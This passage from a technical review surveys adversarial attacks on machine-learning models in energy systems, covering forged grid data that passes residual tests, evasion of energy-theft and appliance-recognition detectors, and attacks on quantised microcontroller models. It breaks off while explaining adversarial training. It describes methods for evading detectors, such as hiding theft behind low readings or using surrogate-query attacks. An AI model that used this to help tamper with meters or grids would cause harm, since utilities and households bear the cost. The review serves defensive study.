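*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) credits Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter with finding this blind spot in 2009. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) gives the corresponding attack for real grids, which are not linear. The attacker adds h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings, where h is the true relation between state and readings.

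Defenders at first proposed tamper-proof, encrypted hardware for some of the sensors, or independent measurements of part of the state. Both are expensive, whereas a learned detector needs only software and past data. It can catch a forgery that passes the residual test, since a physically possible state may still be unusual. For example, home B could draw 4.5 kW while home A draws 0.5 kW, but perhaps it never does at that hour.

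### Attacks on detectors of forged grid data

When an operator uses both a residual test and a learned detector, the attacker has to pass both. The usual approach in the literature starts with a forgery a = Hc and adds a change v, chosen so that the learned detector labels the result normal. But v must also equal H times some vector, or the residual test will catch it. It also must not undo the original forgery. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) makes this point by comparing grids with images, where an attack succeeds as soon as the label changes.

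These rules defeat a plain gradient attack, but not necessarily an attack designed around them. *ConAML* illustrates this with two readings that must satisfy 2x + y = 2 and a loss of 2x² + 2y². At the point (0.4, 1.2), following the gradient would break the rule, but moving along the permitted line still raises the loss about 71% as fast.

The paper's main experiment simulated a standard test grid with 39 connection points and 46 lines, and the detector received the power flow on each line. The training and test data contained about 25,000 records, half of them forged. The detector classified 98.3% of ordinary test records correctly. The researchers then gave the attacker control of 10, 13 or 15 of the 46 readings and tested 1,000 forgeries in each case. The black-box attacker had a surrogate model trained on similar data. It couldn't see the other readings, but it knew the physical relations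 among the ones it controlled.

| Readings controlled | Forgeries detected, white-box | Forgeries detected, black-box |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14.4% |
| 13 | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15 | 0% | 28.1% |

Calculating a black-box attack took 0.13 to 0.21 seconds, short enough to finish between the readings that grid control systems typically collect every 2 to 4 seconds.

An attacker with 15 readings did worse than one with 13, which the paper attributes to the different physical constraints in each case. The researchers picked each set of readings at random, so the larger set needn't contain the smaller one. Their search is also a heuristic that follows the gradient for some readings and works out the rest from the physical relations. In the two-reading illustration above, it moves the wrong way if it treats x as the free reading. A better search might lower all three black-box figures.

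In this study, the attacker's gain is the size of the false change (the square root of the sum of squared changes), not money or damage. With 10 or 13 readings, the black-box change was about half the size of one made by a white-box attacker who ignored physical constraints. With 15, it was slightly larger. The reduction in size was clearer in a second experiment, on flow meters in a water-treatment testbed. Black-box attacks cut the detection rate to between 1% and 2%, but their changes were only about a tenth the size of an unconstrained attacker's.

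*ConAML* also tested an older method that uses a neural network to make forged readings look natural. The learned detector caught none of these readings, but the residual test would have removed over 90% of them because they broke the physical relations.

Those results are from 2020 and used a small, linear grid model. Later studies removed several of the attacker's advantages. *DeeBBAA* (2023) attacked a nonlinear state estimator through a surrogate trained on past readings from a small part of the network. The newest study, *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026), simulated a grid with 300 connection points, using a year of hourly demand from the US grid operator PJM. The attacker doesn't know the grid's layout or anything about the detectors, and sees only past readings from the sensors it controls.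 It uses these to learn roughly how power and voltage vary together, then trains a generator to produce false readings that look normal and respect those relations.

The researchers let the attacker control 10%, 30%, 60% or all of the sensors. Averaged over the four cases, the forgeries evaded ten learned detectors 84% of the time and two versions of the residual test 83% and 86% of the time. The residual test catches about one forgery in six, rather than none, because the attacker's model of the physics is only approximate. If these rates describe the same forgeries, between 68% and 83% of them would pass both an average learned detector and the stricter residual test. By the paper's measure, the attacks distorted the operator's estimate of where the load was by 22%.

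A defender could check the pattern of residuals across the grid instead of their total. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) includes an attack on this defence that distorts the state as far as possible while keeping each residual close to its normal value. All of this concerns high-voltage grids with detectors in a control centre, and a home has far fewer readings to compare.

### Energy theft

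A theft detector that sees only one household's meter has no other reading to check that meter against. The thief's only hard constraint is that consumption can't be negative. As the section on threat models described, a simulated thief got past the detectors of Li and colleagues in 2020 with very low readings. The details of that study affect how far the result applies elsewhere.

The data came from more than 5,000 Irish customers in 2009 and 2010, with 48 half-hourly readings a day. The records contain no known thefts, so the researchers assumed that every customer was honest and simulated theft by distorting each day's readings in one of six ways, such as scaling them down or reversing their order. They trained three kinds of neural network on 180,000 days, half of them distorted. The table gives each detector's ordinary performance, then the share of forged days it flagged and the average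 consumption the thief reported, compared with 32.05 kWh a day for an honest household.

| Detector | Accuracy | Honest days flagged | Forged days flagged, white-box | Forged days flagged, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (reads the day in order) | 97.5% | 2.6% | 0.5%, reporting 0.17 kWh | 21%, reporting 0.28 kWh |
| Convolutional (looks for local patterns) | 93.5% | 7.8% | 0.2%, reporting 0.18 kWh | 31%, reporting 1.59 kWh |
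| Feed-forward (no built-in sense of order) | 86.9% | 10.0% | 0%, reporting 0.76 kWh | 0%, reporting 0.75 kWh |

Even in the thief's worst black-box case, the attack hid about 95% of an average household's consumption. But the study scored each day separately, and real theft goes on for months. At the rates in the table, the recurrent detector would flag a thief about six times in 30 days and an honest household less than once, so a utility that counted alarms over a month could probably still find the thief. Counting alarms wouldn't work with the feed-forward detector, which flagged a tenth of honest days and no forged ones.

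A utility could also compare a household's reported use with its use the previous year, which doesn't require a neural network. The detectors couldn't do this because they judged each day's pattern alone. A report of 0.28 kWh a day is less than most refrigerators use, although an empty house or new solar panels can produce a similar drop. The attack shows that these detectors were easy to fool, but it doesn't show that theft would go unnoticed.

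An extended version of the study, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2020), helps explain which attacks transfer from a surrogate to the real detector. It tested DeepFool, which stops as soon as the model changes its label. An attacker with full knowledge of the three detectors evaded them every time, but an attacker using a surrogate never evaded the recurrent or convolutional detector. The forged day of readings had only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary, and the real detector's boundary was slightly different. A cruder single-step attack, which doesn't stop at the boundary, evaded the recurrent detector more than 90% of the time while reporting 2.9 kWh.

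The review *Data Poisoning* (2024) describes two later studies that generated the readings in other ways. One trained a generator to produce believable low consumption, and the other used reinforcement learning. These attacks don't settle the main doubt about the 2020 results, which is whether detectors trained on artificial thefts resemble those a utility would use.

### Recognising appliances from one meter signal

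Load disaggregation, or appliance recognition, splits a household's total consumption into the shares of individual appliances. In *On the Sensitivity of Deep Load Disaggregation to Adversarial Attacks*, Bousbiat, Himeur and colleagues (2023) used the fast gradient sign method to attack two standard models, with the attacker having full knowledge of both. Both models take a stretch of the total signal as input. Seq2Point estimates an appliance's power at one moment, and Seq2Seq estimates it over the whole stretch. The data came from one British house, with four months for training and a month for testing each appliance.

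The researchers scored the models by F1, here for whether each appliance was on or off.

| Appliance | Seq2Point, no attack | Seq2Point, ε = 0.10 | Seq2Point, ε = 0.25 | Seq2Seq, no attack | Seq2Seq, ε = 0.10 | Seq2Seq, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Kettle | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Microwave | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
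| Fridge | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Bousbiat and colleagues report an average decline of 20% for Seq2Point. That roughly matches the drop at the middle budget, where the mean score falls 22 points, from 0.75 to 0.53. At the smallest budget they tried, 0.01, it falls by only 4 points. Seq2Seq loses about 3 points at the middle budget. Its score may fall less because programs usually average its overlapping estimates for each moment, which would reduce some of the errors.

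The F1 score misses part of the damage. At the middle budget, Seq2Seq's F1 score for the washing machine stays at 0.66 while its average error quadruples from 12.9 to 51.6 W. The researchers counted the machine as on above 500 W, so false loads below that level don't change the score. A customer's app that lists which appliances ran would look normal, but one that estimates their cost would be wrong. The study didn't compare the attack with random noise of the same size, so its results don't show how much of the damage came from choosing the direction of each change.

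Attackers don't need full knowledge of the model. In *Stealthy Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Non-intrusive Load Monitoring Models*, Wang and Srikantha (2021) built surrogates by querying models that recognise six appliances from an hour of one-minute readings. After 1,210 queries, a surrogate matched the output of a model of one Canadian house on 93% of test inputs. For a model trained on 25 US homes, 2,816 queries gave an 84% match. They cite a utility's app, then in testing, that accepted a query every minute. At that rate, 1,210 queries take about 20 hours, whereas querying a battery that makes one forecast an hour would take weeks.

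Their attack aimed to change whether the model thought the furnace was on, and could alter each reading by at most a set percentage. It could also demand a safety margin, so that the surrogate had to be confident in the wrong answer. With a cap of 30% on each change, the results were:

| Margin required | Attacks that fooled the surrogate | Attacks that transferred to the real model |
|---|---|---|
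| 10% | 38% | 61% |
| 30% | 31% | 71% |
| 50% | 21% | 74% |

A larger margin improves transfer for the same reason that DeepFool failed to transfer, but fewer attacks reach that margin within the cap. The last column probably counts only attacks that had already fooled the surrogate. If so, between 16% and 24% of all attempts fooled the real model. It was much easier to hide a running furnace than to make it look as if one was running when none was.

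The harm depends on how the model's output is used. If the attack makes a furnace appear to be off, a home energy manager won't move its use out of the expensive hours. Wang and Srikantha put the furnace's contribution to the monthly bill at $99.72, for a 600 W furnace on Ontario's 2019 tariff. At their prices, that is the cost of running 1 kW day and night. For 600 W it would be about $60, and that is the whole cost of running the furnace, not the extra cost of the attack. A utility that counts on switching off 100 kW of furnaces at the evening peak loses that reserve if the model's output shows them as off already.

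### Anomalies in household consumption

In federated learning, each home trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the updated weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. This keeps load data private, but it also gives every participant the full model, so any of them could mount a white-box attack.

*Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three years of hourly readings from 19 homes in London, Ontario. The models labelled each day as normal or anomalous. As in the Irish study, the anomalies were artificial. Consumption dropped to zero, jumped or fell for an hour or two. The researchers trained the models on unaltered data, then attacked every day in the test set. They compared an LSTM with a transformer, a network that weighs all the hours of the day against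 one another.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Random noise | Single-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, federated | 91.6% | 91.4% | 49.8% | 25.6% |
| LSTM, trained centrally | 95.7% | 94.0% | 50.6% | 18.1% |
| Transformer, federated | 86.7% | 86.1% | 34.1% | 27.1% |
| Transformer, trained centrally | 96.2% | 93.1% | 38.7% | 17.9% |

Random noise did almost no harm, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.32, whereas the single-step attack moved each reading by 0.5. The ten-step attack may have been allowed even larger changes. As the paper describes it, each step can move a reading by 0.5 with no limit on the total, although the paper's plots show less conspicuous changes from this attack than from the single-step one.

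Telila and colleagues conclude that federated models are more vulnerable than central ones. The single-step attack did change more of the federated models' predictions, but the ten-step attack changed more of the central models' predictions.

Under the single-step attack, the federated LSTM still caught 72% of anomalies, down from 85%, but only 38% of its alarms were correct, down from 90%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from false alarms. These wouldn't directly help a thief much, but a utility that got so many might stop investigating alarms. The paper's other experiments altered some homes' training data, which is poisoning rather than evasion.

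### Battery charge

An evasion attack on a learned charge estimator would alter the battery's current and voltage readings to make the estimate wrong. There is little evidence on such attacks. *Exploring Adversarial Threat Models in Cyber Physical Battery Systems* (Padisala, Vyas and Dey, 2024) mentions one earlier study that tested a neural charge estimator under attack, but the paper itself is about the control loop.

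Their attacker adds current to the battery and falsifies the voltage reading to hide this. With a commercial lithium-ion cell, a discharge meant to stop at 50% charge continued to 20%, and a charge meant to stop at 50% continued to 80%. The reported voltage stayed close to what the owner would expect, and in a further test the attack changed the cell's temperature by less than 1 °C. This is more dangerous than a wrong estimate, but it isn't an evasion attack, because the researchers modelled the battery as a simple electrical circuit, with no learned model to attack, and an attacker who can set the current already controls the battery.

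*Invisible Manipulation Deep Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Stealthy Attacks on Battery Energy Management* (2024) is closer to evasion because its attacker falsifies voltage and current readings to create a chosen error in the charge estimate. Here the learned model belongs to the attacker. The residuals stayed below the alarm threshold, but their median rose because the attacker altered only the voltage and current readings. Spreading the same error over a longer time generally made the rise smaller, so a slower attack would be harder to notice. An operator who tracked the median residual as well as the peaks would still have some chance of noticing it.

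### When linked measurements protect the model

Zhang and colleagues' review, cited in the section on threat models, suggests that physical constraints make power-system models harder to fool than image models. The argument is sound but incomplete. If readings depend on one another, many perturbations that a plain budget would allow fail the residual test, but harmful ones may remain. For a linear grid, whether they do depends on which readings the attacker can't change.

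A forgery Hc stays hidden only if it leaves every secured reading unchanged. In the two-home example, an attacker can still move 1.5 kW from home A's reading to home B's if only the line's meter is secured. Securing home B's meter as well rules out any hidden forgery. In general, ruling out hidden forgeries for a state with n unknowns requires at least n independent secured readings. *ConAML* recounts that an attacker who controls more than m − n of m readings can always find a hidden forgery.

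That rule explains why the physical relations between readings didn't protect the detector in *ConAML*. A linear model of a grid with 39 connection points has 38 unknown voltage angles, because one point serves as the reference. With 46 readings, m − n is 8, and the attackers controlled 10, 13 and 15 readings. The physical relations reduced the ten-reading attacker's choices from ten independent directions to as few as two, but two were enough to cut detection to 14%. To rule out hidden forgeries completely, the operator would have to secure 38 independent readings out of 46, which is why the cost of secure hardware became an objection.

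Attackers don't need perfectly consistent readings either, because a test has to tolerate ordinary meter errors. With the 0.3 kW threshold in the two-home example, an attacker who controls only home A's meter can lower its reading by up to 0.3 × √3 ≈ 0.52 kW without raising an alarm. The fitted load for home A then falls by up to two thirds of that, or 0.35 kW, so secured readings limit the damage but don't eliminate it.

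A home has an advantage over a national grid here because it has few unknowns. If separate meters measure the grid connection, the solar panels, the battery and the household's load, there are four readings and three unknowns, so securing three of the readings would rule out an exact forgery. But in many homes all four would pass through the same gateway, and an intruder there could rewrite them together. If a controller has no load meter and calculates the load from the other three readings, it has no spare reading to check them against.

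A residual test on the home's meters also can't reveal false values in inputs such as the outdoor temperature or the price of electricity, because no circuit law connects them to the current in a wire.

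## Bench tests: attacks on compressed models running on microcontrollers

Circuit laws cannot expose a false outdoor temperature, but a microcontroller may round the reading before its model uses it, which can erase an attacker's small change. The simulations of load, price and theft models ran on ordinary computers, where models normally run at full precision (32 bits). Researchers have disagreed about whether quantising a model to 8 bits makes it harder to fool.

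### What rounding does to an attack

Suppose a battery controller stores outdoor temperatures between −20 and 40 °C as 8-bit numbers. Eight bits allow 256 values, or 255 steps, so each step covers 60/255 ≈ 0.24 °C. For a temperature T, the chip stores

q = round((T + 20) × 255/60)

The table shows what happens if the true temperature is 5 °C and an attacker raises the reading.

| Reading | Before rounding | Stored number | Change the model receives |
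|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 °C | 106.25 | 106 | – |
| 5.05 °C | 106.46 | 106 | none |
| 5.10 °C | 106.68 | 107 | 0.24 °C |
| 7.00 °C | 114.75 | 115 | 2.12 °C |

Rounding erases the 0.05-degree change. The 0.1-degree change has more than twice its intended effect because it moves the stored number a full step. The 2-degree change spans about 8.5 steps, so rounding barely affects it. In the linear battery model from the theory section, the 2-degree change lowers the load forecast by 0.085 kW instead of 0.08 kW.

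A graph of that forecast against temperature is a staircase. The slope is zero on every step and undefined at every jump, so the exact gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow.

Estimating the slope from queries can fail too. The unrounded model's slope is −0.04 kW per degree. At 5 °C, an attacker who nudges the temperature up and down by 0.05 degrees gets the same forecast both times and estimates a slope of zero. At 5.06 °C, nudges of 0.01 degrees happen to straddle a jump in the forecast, and the estimate is nearly 12 times too steep. But nudges of 2 degrees from 5 °C give exactly the right slope. Rounding makes estimates from small nudges unreliable, but the forecast still falls overall as the temperature rises, and an attacker can exploit that.

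Rounding also protects a model with many inputs less than the thermometer example suggests. Suppose the controller stores 24 hourly loads between 0 and 10 kW in steps of 0.039 kW, and an attacker lowers each load by 0.01 kW. Rounding erases about three quarters of the changes, but about six of the loads will be close enough to the edge of a step to drop by the full 0.039 kW. The total therefore falls by about 0.24 kW, the same as without rounding. An attacker who knows where the edges are could get the same result by altering only those six loads.

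The size of a temperature step depends heavily on the number of bits. With 4 bits, a step would be 4 degrees, so rounding would erase a 2-degree change half the time and double it the other half. With 16 bits, a step would be less than a thousandth of a degree. Results for very low precision are therefore a poor guide to 8-bit chips.

A quantised network usually also rounds its activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next. A change to the input that survives the first rounding can still vanish or grow in later layers.

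### Are 8-bit models safer?

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre trained 1- to 4-bit networks and attacked them on ordinary computers (*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, 2019). One of their tasks was to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks.

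A single-step gradient attack left the 1-bit network with 66% accuracy and the full-precision network with 12%. A stronger attack cut these to 11% and 3%, removing most of the 1-bit network's apparent advantage. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the stronger attack's success to a straight-through estimator, which calculates gradients as if the rounding function were a straight line rather than a staircase.

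They also ran an attack called ZOO, which estimates gradients from small changes to the input. When they rounded only the weights, ZOO cut accuracy to 0%, as it did at full precision. When they also rounded the activations to between 2 and 4 bits, accuracy under ZOO was 73 to 83%. A different query attack, better suited to functions with abrupt jumps, still cut those networks' accuracy to 0%. ZOO had therefore failed because of gradient masking, not because the networks were robust. They concluded that quantisation offers very poor protection, although attacks built at one precision often failed at another.

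Later papers differ on how quantisation affects robustness. A review, *TinyML Security* (2024), reports that the 1- to 4-bit networks performed much like full-precision ones under attack, though it calls quantisation a weak defence. *Recti-Q* (2026) cites studies in which quantisation made models more vulnerable.

Costa and Pinto (2024) made the best case for 8-bit models in *David and Goliath*. They tested three image classifiers built for microcontrollers, which recognised CIFAR-10 objects, people and coffee-plant diseases. Each had a full-precision, a 16-bit and an 8-bit version, and quantisation reduced accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point. The pair ran some attacks directly on the quantised models. They ran others on the full-precision version and then fed the altered images to the quantised models.

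The table gives the accuracy left on CIFAR-10, where the 8-bit model scored 87.5% without an attack.

| Attack | Full precision | 8-bit, attacked directly | 8-bit, images copied from full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square (tries random square patches, with small changes) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary (starts with a large change and shrinks it) | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
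| AutoAttack (a set of strong attacks, mostly gradient-based) | 7.1% | not possible | 9.8% |

The 8-bit model seemed immune to ZOO when attacked directly, but more than half of the images that ZOO had altered to fool the full-precision model also fooled the 8-bit model. An attack built for a different model should work better than a direct attack only if something is obstructing the direct one. Costa and Pinto recognised this as gradient masking. When they estimated gradients by making small changes to the input, 88% of the values were zero for the 8-bit model, compared with 70% for the full-precision model.

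They nevertheless concluded that 8-bit models are generally more robust, because an input has to change more before the label does. The Boundary attack fooled both versions, but it changed the 8-bit model's images about seven times as much, by an average straight-line distance of 1.38 instead of 0.19. Their AutoAttack results cast doubt on this explanation. AutoAttack fooled the 8-bit model on most images with changes that averaged only 0.17 before rounding, so most images were much closer than 1.38 to one the model would mislabel. The larger figure probably reflects how badly the Boundary attack works on a model whose output changes in steps.

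The Boundary attack's images also transferred poorly. Similarly, in the previous section, forgeries that had only just crossed a surrogate's decision boundary failed against the real theft detectors. Rounding can easily push such an input back across the boundary.

### The 2026 attack through a surrogate

To succeed, AutoAttack still needed the full-precision original, which a manufacturer wouldn't normally publish. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who has only the device and sees only the label it outputs. The attacker feeds the device 50,000 images, records the labels and trains a full-precision surrogate on the images and labels. The surrogate has ordinary gradients, so the attacker can use it to calculate changes to images and then feed the altered images to the device. Each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

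| Model | No attack | Single-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Person detector, 8-bit | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Person detector, full precision | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

The attack cut the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 47 points, compared with only 20 for the best of the attacks in Costa and Pinto's study that used the model's confidence scores. Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that gradient masking had made quantised models look safer than they were. The nearly equal results for the 8-bit and full-precision versions support this conclusion.

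Their further claim, that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware, is much less convincing, because the full-precision models did about as badly. Precision made more difference to the rival attacks, which worked far better on full-precision models. The comparison with those rivals is also uneven, because they came from the earlier study and used different limits. The Square attack in the table above, for example, changed each colour value by about a third as much.

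The same figures are evidence against a claim in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) that transferred attacks are often more successful against quantised models than against full-precision ones. Here the two kinds of model differed by only one or two points, and not always in the same direction.

The 50,000 queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on which of three microcontroller boards ran the model. On the fastest board, the camera's 30 frames per second limited the query rate. A direct Square attack would have taken 9 to 136 hours. The attacker also had the advantage of using images from the same collection that was used to train the target.

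The person detector's better result matters for energy devices because arc detectors and theft detectors also choose between two labels. The 2026 attacker's surrogate is a likelier explanation for that result than the number of classes, although Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that with only two classes, an attacker has to push an image further to reach the wrong one. The surrogate was only about 70 to 72% accurate, and a two-way label gave it less information per query than a ten-way label would. AutoAttack, calculated on the full-precision original, had cut the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's 8-bit person detector from 91% to 2.2%. A thief or vandal with an arc or theft detector's original weights would probably not face the same difficulty as the 2026 attacker.

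### Pruned models and time series

Pruning also shrinks a model, by removing the weights that matter least, usually the smallest. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) compared quantisation and pruning on brain recordings, which are time series like a load curve but with 22 channels sampled 250 times a second. The models classified which of four movements a person was imagining.

This is a hard task, and the main network was right only 57% of the time without an attack. Under the same gradient attack, its accuracy fell to 22.8% at full precision, 22.6% in 8 bits and 23.6% with half the weights removed, so none of the three versions was meaningfully safer. With 70% of the weights removed, the attack lowered accuracy by only two points, from 26% to 24%. But guessing would score 25%, so that model was barely better than guessing even before the attack. Reporting only the drop in accuracy could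 make such a model look robust.

Rehman and Shafique also measured how well attacks transfer between versions, using

transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under the transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under a direct attack)

An efficiency of 1 means that a copied attack does as much damage as one made for the model itself. Attacks copied from the full-precision model to the 8-bit version had an efficiency of 0.99 for the main network and 0.98 for a second one. For attacks copied to the half-pruned versions, the figures were 0.96 and 0.90. Pruning therefore makes a stolen full-precision model slightly less useful to an attacker, but not by enough to rely on as a defence.

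The full-precision and 8-bit gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Costa and Pinto had reported a similarity of 0 for two of their three image models, even in 16 bits. That is hard to reconcile with their AutoAttack results, which were almost the same for the 16-bit and full-precision CIFAR-10 models (8.0% and 7.1%). Rehman and Shafique simulated the quantised arithmetic so that gradients could pass through it, which let them attack the 8-bit models directly. They then ran 8-bit versions on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer far more powerful than a microcontroller, and the predictions matched the simulation in 95 to 98% of cases.

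Attacks that make large changes to the input transfer even to models with very low precision. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that adversarial patches, which heavily alter one small area of an image, still succeeded more than 70% of the time against 2-bit models. For a load forecaster, the nearest equivalent would be a few badly wrong readings among many correct ones.

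In *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) used a desktop computer to calculate single-step attacks and then ran the models on two small boards. A Raspberry Pi classified handwritten digits, and an ESP32 microcontroller, the type of chip in the Zapopan solar box, classified gestures from a short time series of sensor readings.

At an attack strength of 0.31, the attack changed the labels of 67.9% of digits, the same share as on the desktop. On the ESP32, the model misclassified 12% of gestures at a strength of 0.01, 31% at 0.1 and 96% at 0.9. Shah and colleagues conclude that the choice of hardware makes little difference to the danger. The results show at least that an attack that works on a desktop can also work on a small board.

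These results are weaker evidence about quantisation, because the study does not state that the models on the boards used 8-bit numbers. The model files shrank by a factor of two to three, whereas storing every weight in 8 bits instead of 32 would normally shrink the weights by a factor of four. The gesture model also misclassified about 8% of its inputs before any attack, so the weakest attack may have added only a few percentage points to its error rate. An attack strength of 0.9 is probably far too large to be subtle, though that depends on how the researchers scaled the readings.

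Distillation, another compression method, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Costa and Pinto tested distilled models, but as a defence rather than to save memory. Developers can also train a model with later compression in mind. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) describes a method meant to preserve certified bounds after pruning or quantisation.

### What should carry over to energy devices

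All these hardware tests used classifiers, and most used images. Energy models often take a short series of numbers and output another number, such as a load in kilowatts. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attacked household forecasts, which are numerical, but only in simulation. The claim that 8-bit forecasters are vulnerable is therefore an inference from other kinds of model.

Some of that inference is safe because it depends only on arithmetic. Huckelberry and colleagues' image attack changed each colour value by up to 8 levels, and the 2-degree temperature attack changes the stored number by 8 or 9 steps, so rounding the input should be about equally effective against both. The chip may also round the forecast. If it stores forecasts between 0 and 10 kW in 8 bits, each step is 0.039 kW, so an attack that changes the forecast by 0.08 kW still moves the stored result by about two steps.

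In some forecasters, rounding could even help an attacker. TinyCast rescales each window of readings by its own lowest and highest values before the 8-bit calculation, and Steinhauser warns that a single extreme value can upset this rescaling. If a home's loads range from 0 to 5 kW, the rounding step is 0.02 kW. One false reading of 50 kW raises the step to 0.2 kW, leaving about 26 steps instead of 255 to represent the home's real consumption. A simple limit on plausible readings would stop that reading, but a smaller spike would still make the rounding coarser, to a lesser degree.

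Gradient masking should carry over as well, since it comes from the rounding steps in quantization, whatever the data describe. A maker who tests an 8-bit load forecaster with small input changes could easily get a reassuring but meaningless result. They should at least repeat the attack on the full-precision version and then test the altered inputs on the 8-bit one.

Even a device that doesn't quantise its model can have flat regions, where the gradient is zero. The Zapopan box stores its weights in 32 bits, but its software limits every forecast to between 0 and 6.4 V. It also sets the forecast to zero whenever the light sensor reads zero, a rule that Lara Pinal and colleagues added to prevent false output at night. An attacker can still make the forecast wrong without using a gradient, by covering the light sensor completely.

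The danger of shared firmware also applies to energy devices, and Huckelberry and colleagues add that many embedded devices are difficult or impossible to update. They give the example of a reusable attack in which a sticker hides a car from a parking monitor. The energy equivalent would be a single false temperature curve that works in most homes, which needs to be tested separately.

The sizes of the changes probably don't carry over from photographs to energy data. Eight levels out of 255 is about 3% of the range, which may be hard to see in a photograph but is 0.3 kW in a home whose load ranges up to 10 kW. An attacker also has many more numbers to change in a photograph. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), while the home battery's model has 25 inputs. By the √(3n) formula from the section on theory, the worst change to a linear model's inputs moves its output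 96 times as far as typical random noise with 3,072 inputs, but only 8.7 times as far with 25. Negligible changes to each pixel can therefore add up to a wrong label, while an attacker on a short series may need much larger changes.

Query counts carry over even less well from one setup to another. An installed device that makes a forecast every 15 minutes would need about 17 months to answer 50,000 queries, while an arc detector on a bench could answer them in under a minute.

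An attacker may also need far fewer queries, because a number gives more information than a label. A linear model with 25 inputs has only 26 unknown values, so 26 well-chosen queries would reveal it almost exactly. Real networks are more complicated, but Wang and Srikantha's surrogates for appliance recognition needed fewer than 3,000 queries. If the attacker can see only whether a battery charged, though, each query gives a single yes or no, and the person detector, with its poor surrogate, is a better guide to what the attacker could achieve.

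### A test that would close the gap

The missing experiment is an attack on an 8-bit household load forecaster running on a microcontroller, compared with attacks on the same model in 16 bits and at full precision. TinyCast is a good candidate because Steinhauser has published its weights and code, and it already runs on an STM32H753 board, from the same chip family as the fastest board in the 2026 attack. Quantisation raised its forecast error by only about 2% across 97 benchmark tasks, so a large difference between the versions under attack would be easy to distinguish from the ordinary loss of accuracy.

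TinyCast takes only past values of the series it forecasts as input, so studying corrupted weather feeds would require a second, smaller model that also takes temperature. Both models should forecast for homes that are not in their training data.

The researchers would state the attacker's limits in kilowatts and degrees, and an altered reading would keep the same false value in every forecast that uses it. Where a home has several meters, the false readings would also have to pass a residual test. The attacker should control only recent readings. TinyCast can use 2,048 past values, which is three weeks of data at 15-minute intervals, so an attacker who broke in a day earlier could have altered less than 5% of them.

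At each precision, the experiment would compare five kinds of change within the same limits:

- random noise, keeping the most harmful of many draws;
- a direct query attack, with both small and large nudges;
- a gradient attack with a straight-through estimator;
- an attack calculated on the full-precision model and copied across;
- an attack through surrogates trained on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

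The researchers should measure more than forecast error. They should use each forecast to run a simple battery rule, then record how often the battery charges at the wrong time and what that costs the household. TinyCast outputs nine values for each future moment, from a low estimate to a high one, and an attack that widens this range without moving the middle could still mislead a cautious controller. TinyCast also forecasts in blocks of 48 steps and feeds the middle estimate of one block into the next. At 15-minute intervals, an error in the first 12 hours could therefore distort the following 12.

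A failed query attack on the 8-bit model would not show that the model is robust, because gradient masking would also make the attack fail. The copied and straight-through attacks are the deciding tests. If they move the 8-bit forecast about as far as the full-precision forecast, rounding gives the household no real protection. If both move it much less, and no surrogate attack does better, the 8-bit forecaster is probably harder to fool.

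## Experiments with defences that change the model

If an 8-bit load forecaster failed that test, its maker could retrain the same network, combine it with others or choose a different kind of model. In judging each option, it helps to know whether researchers tested it with an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence), how much it reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy), and whether it fits in the device's memory.

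### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over the training data. Heinrich and colleagues write the adversarial version as a minimum over the weights θ of a maximum over the perturbations δ:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

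Here f is the model with weights θ. As in the section on theory, L is the loss and S is the set of permitted perturbations. The outer part is ordinary training. The inner part is an attack, which developers usually approximate with projected gradient descent.

The linear battery model from the theory section is simple enough to follow through one round of training. Its weights were 0.6 for the last hour's load, 0.3 for yesterday's load at the same hour and −0.04 for temperature. The attacker could change each load by 0.1 kW and the temperature by 2 degrees.

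1. The training computer takes a recorded evening on which the true load was 2.4 kW. With the current weights the forecast is 2.3 kW, an error of 0.1 kW.
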